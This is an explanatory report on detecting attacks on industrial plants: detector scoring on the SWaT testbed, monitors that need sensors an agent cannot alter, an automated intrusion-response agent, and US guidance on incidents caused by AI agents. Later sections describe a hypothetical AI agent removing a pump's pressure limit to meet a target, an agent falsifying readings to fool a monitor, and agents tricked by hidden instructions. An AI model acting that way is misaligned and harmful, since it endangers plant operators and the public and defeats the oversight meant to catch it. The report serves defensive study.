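Researchers ran 20 attacks on a tank in the SWaT water-treatment testbed, staying below the alarm threshold for an average of 40 minutes per attack. A monitor that kept a running total could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. A monitor that judged each reading separately could do so only with a very low threshold, which caused many false alarms.

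The researchers considered one false alarm every 170 minutes tolerable. That is between eight and nine a day for one tank, or about 100 a day for a utility with 12 such tanks. The estimate is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, long enough for only about three false alarms.

### Scores that flatter a detector

Papers on SWaT usually report an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are genuine) with recall R (the share of attacked seconds that the detector flags):

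$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. Before scoring, many researchers apply "point adjustment", which credits a detector with every second of an attack if it flags any one of them. This can give an excellent score to a detector that uses no information about the plant, although there is a reasonable case for it because an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating.

Suppose a program flags 1 per cent of all seconds at random and every attack lasts 10 minutes. The chance that it flags at least one of an attack's 600 seconds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. According to *SRLR* (2025), attacks make up about 12.14 per cent of SWaT's test data. The random program's scores would be roughly these:

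| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each second counts separately | 12% | 1% | 0.02 |
| One flagged second counts for the whole attack | 93% | 99.8% | 0.96 |

An adjusted score of 0.96 on SWaT could therefore come from a very good detector or from a random one. The adjustment also gives full credit for an alarm in the last second of an attack, when the tank may already have overflowed.

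*PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector that learns how the plant's signals normally vary together, was evaluated without the adjustment, and its designers call the evaluation conservative for that reason. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the detector's scores on validation data, so about 1 per cent of comparable normal periods would exceed it. If the detector scored a new period every second, it would flag about 864 normal periods a day, although one disturbance could cause many of those alarms.

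Attacks are also far rarer at a real plant than in the test data, so a much larger share of the plant's alarms would be false, as with the detectors for vehicle messages.

The labels used to score detectors are open to argument. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) points out that SWaT can take a long time to return to its normal cycle after an attack ends. If the label changes back to "normal" as soon as the attack stops, a detector's alarms during the recovery are counted as false positives, even though the plant is still behaving abnormally.

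### The harm possible before an alarm

Urbina and colleagues have a more basic objection to detection rates, which is that an intruder who knows how the detector works can stay below its threshold, making the detection rate zero however good the detector is. They argue that researchers should instead measure how far an intruder could push the process in a given time without setting off an alarm, and compare detectors that have the same time between false alarms. A good detector forces the intruder to keep the process so close to normal that little damage is possible.

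This measure distinguished between detectors that had looked equally good. A simple model of the testbed's acidity caught every attack in the team's first trials, but it performed much worse than a more detailed model against an intruder who adapted to the detector. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's membranes, pipes and probes. None of the models could prevent this damage indefinitely, but the most detailed one would have delayed it for more than five minutes, and a simpler one for less than three.

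The way a plant controls its process also affects what tampering does to it. In a simulated power grid, the researchers compared an ordinary controller with one that also responds to accumulated error, a common design called integral control. When someone tampered with the equipment that carried out the controller's commands, the integral controller returned the grid's frequency to normal, though it could still swing widely at first, while the ordinary controller left the frequency permanently wrong. Neither design helped against a false sensor reading, because a controller has to measure an error before it can correct it.

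### Sensors that the agent cannot write to

Physics-based detection fails completely if an intruder controls every sensor and actuator. The intruder can then report the readings the monitor predicts while doing something else to the plant, so the error stays at zero and the running total never grows. The falsified displays of 2026 deceived operators in a similar way.

The monitor therefore needs at least one source of information that the agent it watches cannot alter. For a tank that might overflow, the best choice is a second level sensor with its own wiring, because it measures the quantity that the limit applies to. If an agent falsified the readings for both flow and the first level sensor, the second sensor would still show the water rising. A trusted flow meter alone is less useful, because the monitor has to infer the level from the flow. The same principle applied at traffic signals,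 where roadside cameras could check the positions that vehicles reported.

The monitor also needs an independent record of the commands. Urbina and colleagues considered cases in which the monitor receives a correct command but the pump receives a different one. A meter on the pump's power supply would show whether the pump was running. The monitor's model, allowance and threshold also need protection, because an agent that could raise the threshold would not have to falsify any readings.

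Few utilities can afford to duplicate every sensor, but they can check related sensors against each other. In the data from the American utility, which had more than 100 controllers, Urbina and colleagues found thousands of pairs of signals that moved together. A model of two related signals limited an intruder more than a model of one signal did, provided the intruder had altered only one of the two. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) cites earlier work showing that good detection needs both physical readings and network communication patterns, because an attack may appear in only one of them.

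### What should follow an alarm

Urbina and colleagues called responding to alarms one of the biggest challenges left for future work. An alarm shows that the readings and the model disagree, but it may not identify the cause. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) warns that detectors based on correlation often misidentify the source of an attack, which makes the response less effective. If the tank's level sensor is giving false readings, restarting the pump controller will interrupt the process without correcting them.

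The table compares some possible responses at a water tank.

| Response | If the alarm is genuine | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Send someone to read the gauge | Confirms the problem, perhaps too late | Costs a visit |
| Cut off the agent's ability to send commands | Stops further changes but does not undo earlier ones | Interrupts the agent's work |
| Ignore the suspect sensor and estimate the level | Keeps the plant running for a while | Makes control less accurate |
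| Stop the inlet pump through a separate circuit | Prevents an overflow | Interrupts the supply |
| Restart the controller | May remove an intruder, and the evidence | Interrupts control |

Cutting off the agent is usually the best first step, because it takes little effort and can be automated. It works only if the plant can run without the agent. Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, that CISA had issued guidance on defending against AI-driven attacks.

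Members of Urbina's team had earlier studied the third response. When their detector found a sensor giving false readings, the controller ignored that sensor and estimated the state of the process from the commands it had sent. They checked that a false alarm would never drive the process into an unsafe state, which is a better test of an automatic response than how often it triggers. But such an estimate drifts. In the invented tank, a 1 per cent error in the inflow would shift the estimated level by 90 millimetres an hour. With 300 millimetres to spare, the controller would need a real measurement within about three hours.

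### An agent that decides whether to restart a process

The automated response agent that Pogorelec described comes from *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, September 2026), a study at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Le and Stadler built a software copy of a plant with three supervisory computers, two programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent could do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset rebooted the target and changed its credentials and network address to shut out an intruder.

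The agent tried to keep its total penalty low. The penalty rose by 10 points for each period with a corrupted tank process, 3 for resetting a process and 2 for resetting a computer. It also rose by up to 3.5 points a period for each computer that an intruder had entered or studied, which gave the agent a reason to act before the intruder reached a tank.

These penalties determine how readily a defender interrupts the plant. The researchers compared their agents with a simple rule that weighs the two penalties, much like the earlier choice about when to disconnect a plant from its office. With a penalty of 3 points for a reset and 10 for a corrupted process, the rule resets a process once the probability of corruption passes 30 per cent. At that probability, about seven resets in ten would interrupt a healthy process. An owner who thought an interruption was worse than 3 points implies would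 have to raise the penalty for a reset.

The best of the trained agents kept 500 guesses about how far the intruder had got and updated them from the network traffic. It beat the simple rule in simulation. On the software plant, it did almost as well against three types of attacker as an agent that could see everything. One type changed its approach after each reset. But Pogorelec points out that the agent updates its guesses with a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender may not have. Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or against other kinds of attack.

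They also left operational safety for future work. A reset carries a 3-point penalty whether the tank is half full or about to overflow. Their model assumes that a reset returns the process to normal at once, whereas the real tanks in Singapore could take a long time to recover. The agent's success is therefore good evidence that software can infer an intruder's progress from traffic, but weak evidence that the software should be allowed to restart a live process.

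*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its automated defender loses points for unsafe actions during training, but a separate "shield" enforces the hard safety limits regardless of what the defender has learned. Because the shield is a form of access control, the defender must not be able to tamper with it.

### Official guidance on incidents caused by AI agents

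US agencies have begun to treat misbehaviour by an agent as a distinct type of incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical actuators without authority.

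An AI agent that removed a pump's pressure limit to meet a production target would fit this definition, even if no damage resulted. If an intruder had used hidden instructions to trick the agent into doing this, the agencies would not count it as primarily a control incident, because they treat actions directed by an adversary as instructed. The plant's operators would see the same missing limit and need the same first response in both cases. Afterwards, the remedy may be to retrain or replace the agent in the first case and to keep hostile text away from it in the second.

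The agencies advise owners to:

- give an agent only the access its task requires, and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway
- expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently
- decide on responses in advance and build ways to enforce them automatically
- practise those responses in drills
- use AI to test the controls only where an action outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems

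Two of the ten practices are to validate and secure the monitors, and to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work. At a plant, verifying containment should include checking the controllers' programs for changes the agent made before anyone stopped it. The agencies also ask organisations to record near-misses, such as a locked controller blocking an agent's attempt to change a limit.

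The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. A water utility would have to adapt it, since terminating an agent in a test environment is much simpler than removing one that is running a pump. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists monitoring, evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as areas for further work.

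### Whether monitoring should come before AI

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that industrial companies should install monitoring before they give AI a larger role. He says that companies are moving AI from supporting roles into controlling physical processes, often under pressure from boards and investors. Many already cannot tell whether an incident was an attack, a malfunction or an operator's mistake, because they recorded too little of what happened inside the plant. Software that makes its own decisions gives investigators another possible cause to rule out.

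Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring took an average of five days to detect and contain ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The industry average was 42 days. The comparison probably overstates the effect of monitoring, since companies that can afford it are also likely to have more security staff and better backups. Dragos also sells this kind of monitoring. The argument about investigations is stronger. At Petro Rabigh, specialists blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical fault, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

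The main objection is that an alarm may come too late. Monitoring prevents harm only if

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

In the invented tank, water that is 300 millimetres below the rim and rising by 1.5 millimetres a second overflows after 200 seconds. The monitor detects the stuck sensor in 5 seconds, leaving 195 seconds to respond. That is ample time for an automatic switch to stop the pump, barely enough for an operator in the control room, and far too little for someone to drive to the site. If a pressure surge bursts a pipe in two seconds, a monitor that needs five samples, taken one per second, is too slow to help.

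Faster sampling and earlier warnings can help in some of these cases. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) describes a reactor in which a standard detector raises no alarm before the level passes its safety limit. The paper proposes a system that calculates whether hidden tampering could push the process into danger before the detector raised an alarm. It warns operators when that becomes too likely, even without evidence of an attack. They can then move the process further from its limit, though this reduces output somewhat.

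For the fastest processes, a relief valve or another physical limit has to come before both the AI and the monitoring. Lee's order makes more sense for tanks, reservoirs and other slow equipment, where an alarm leaves time to act. It also makes sense for any plant whose owner wants to know why a limit failed, even if a relief valve prevented the damage.
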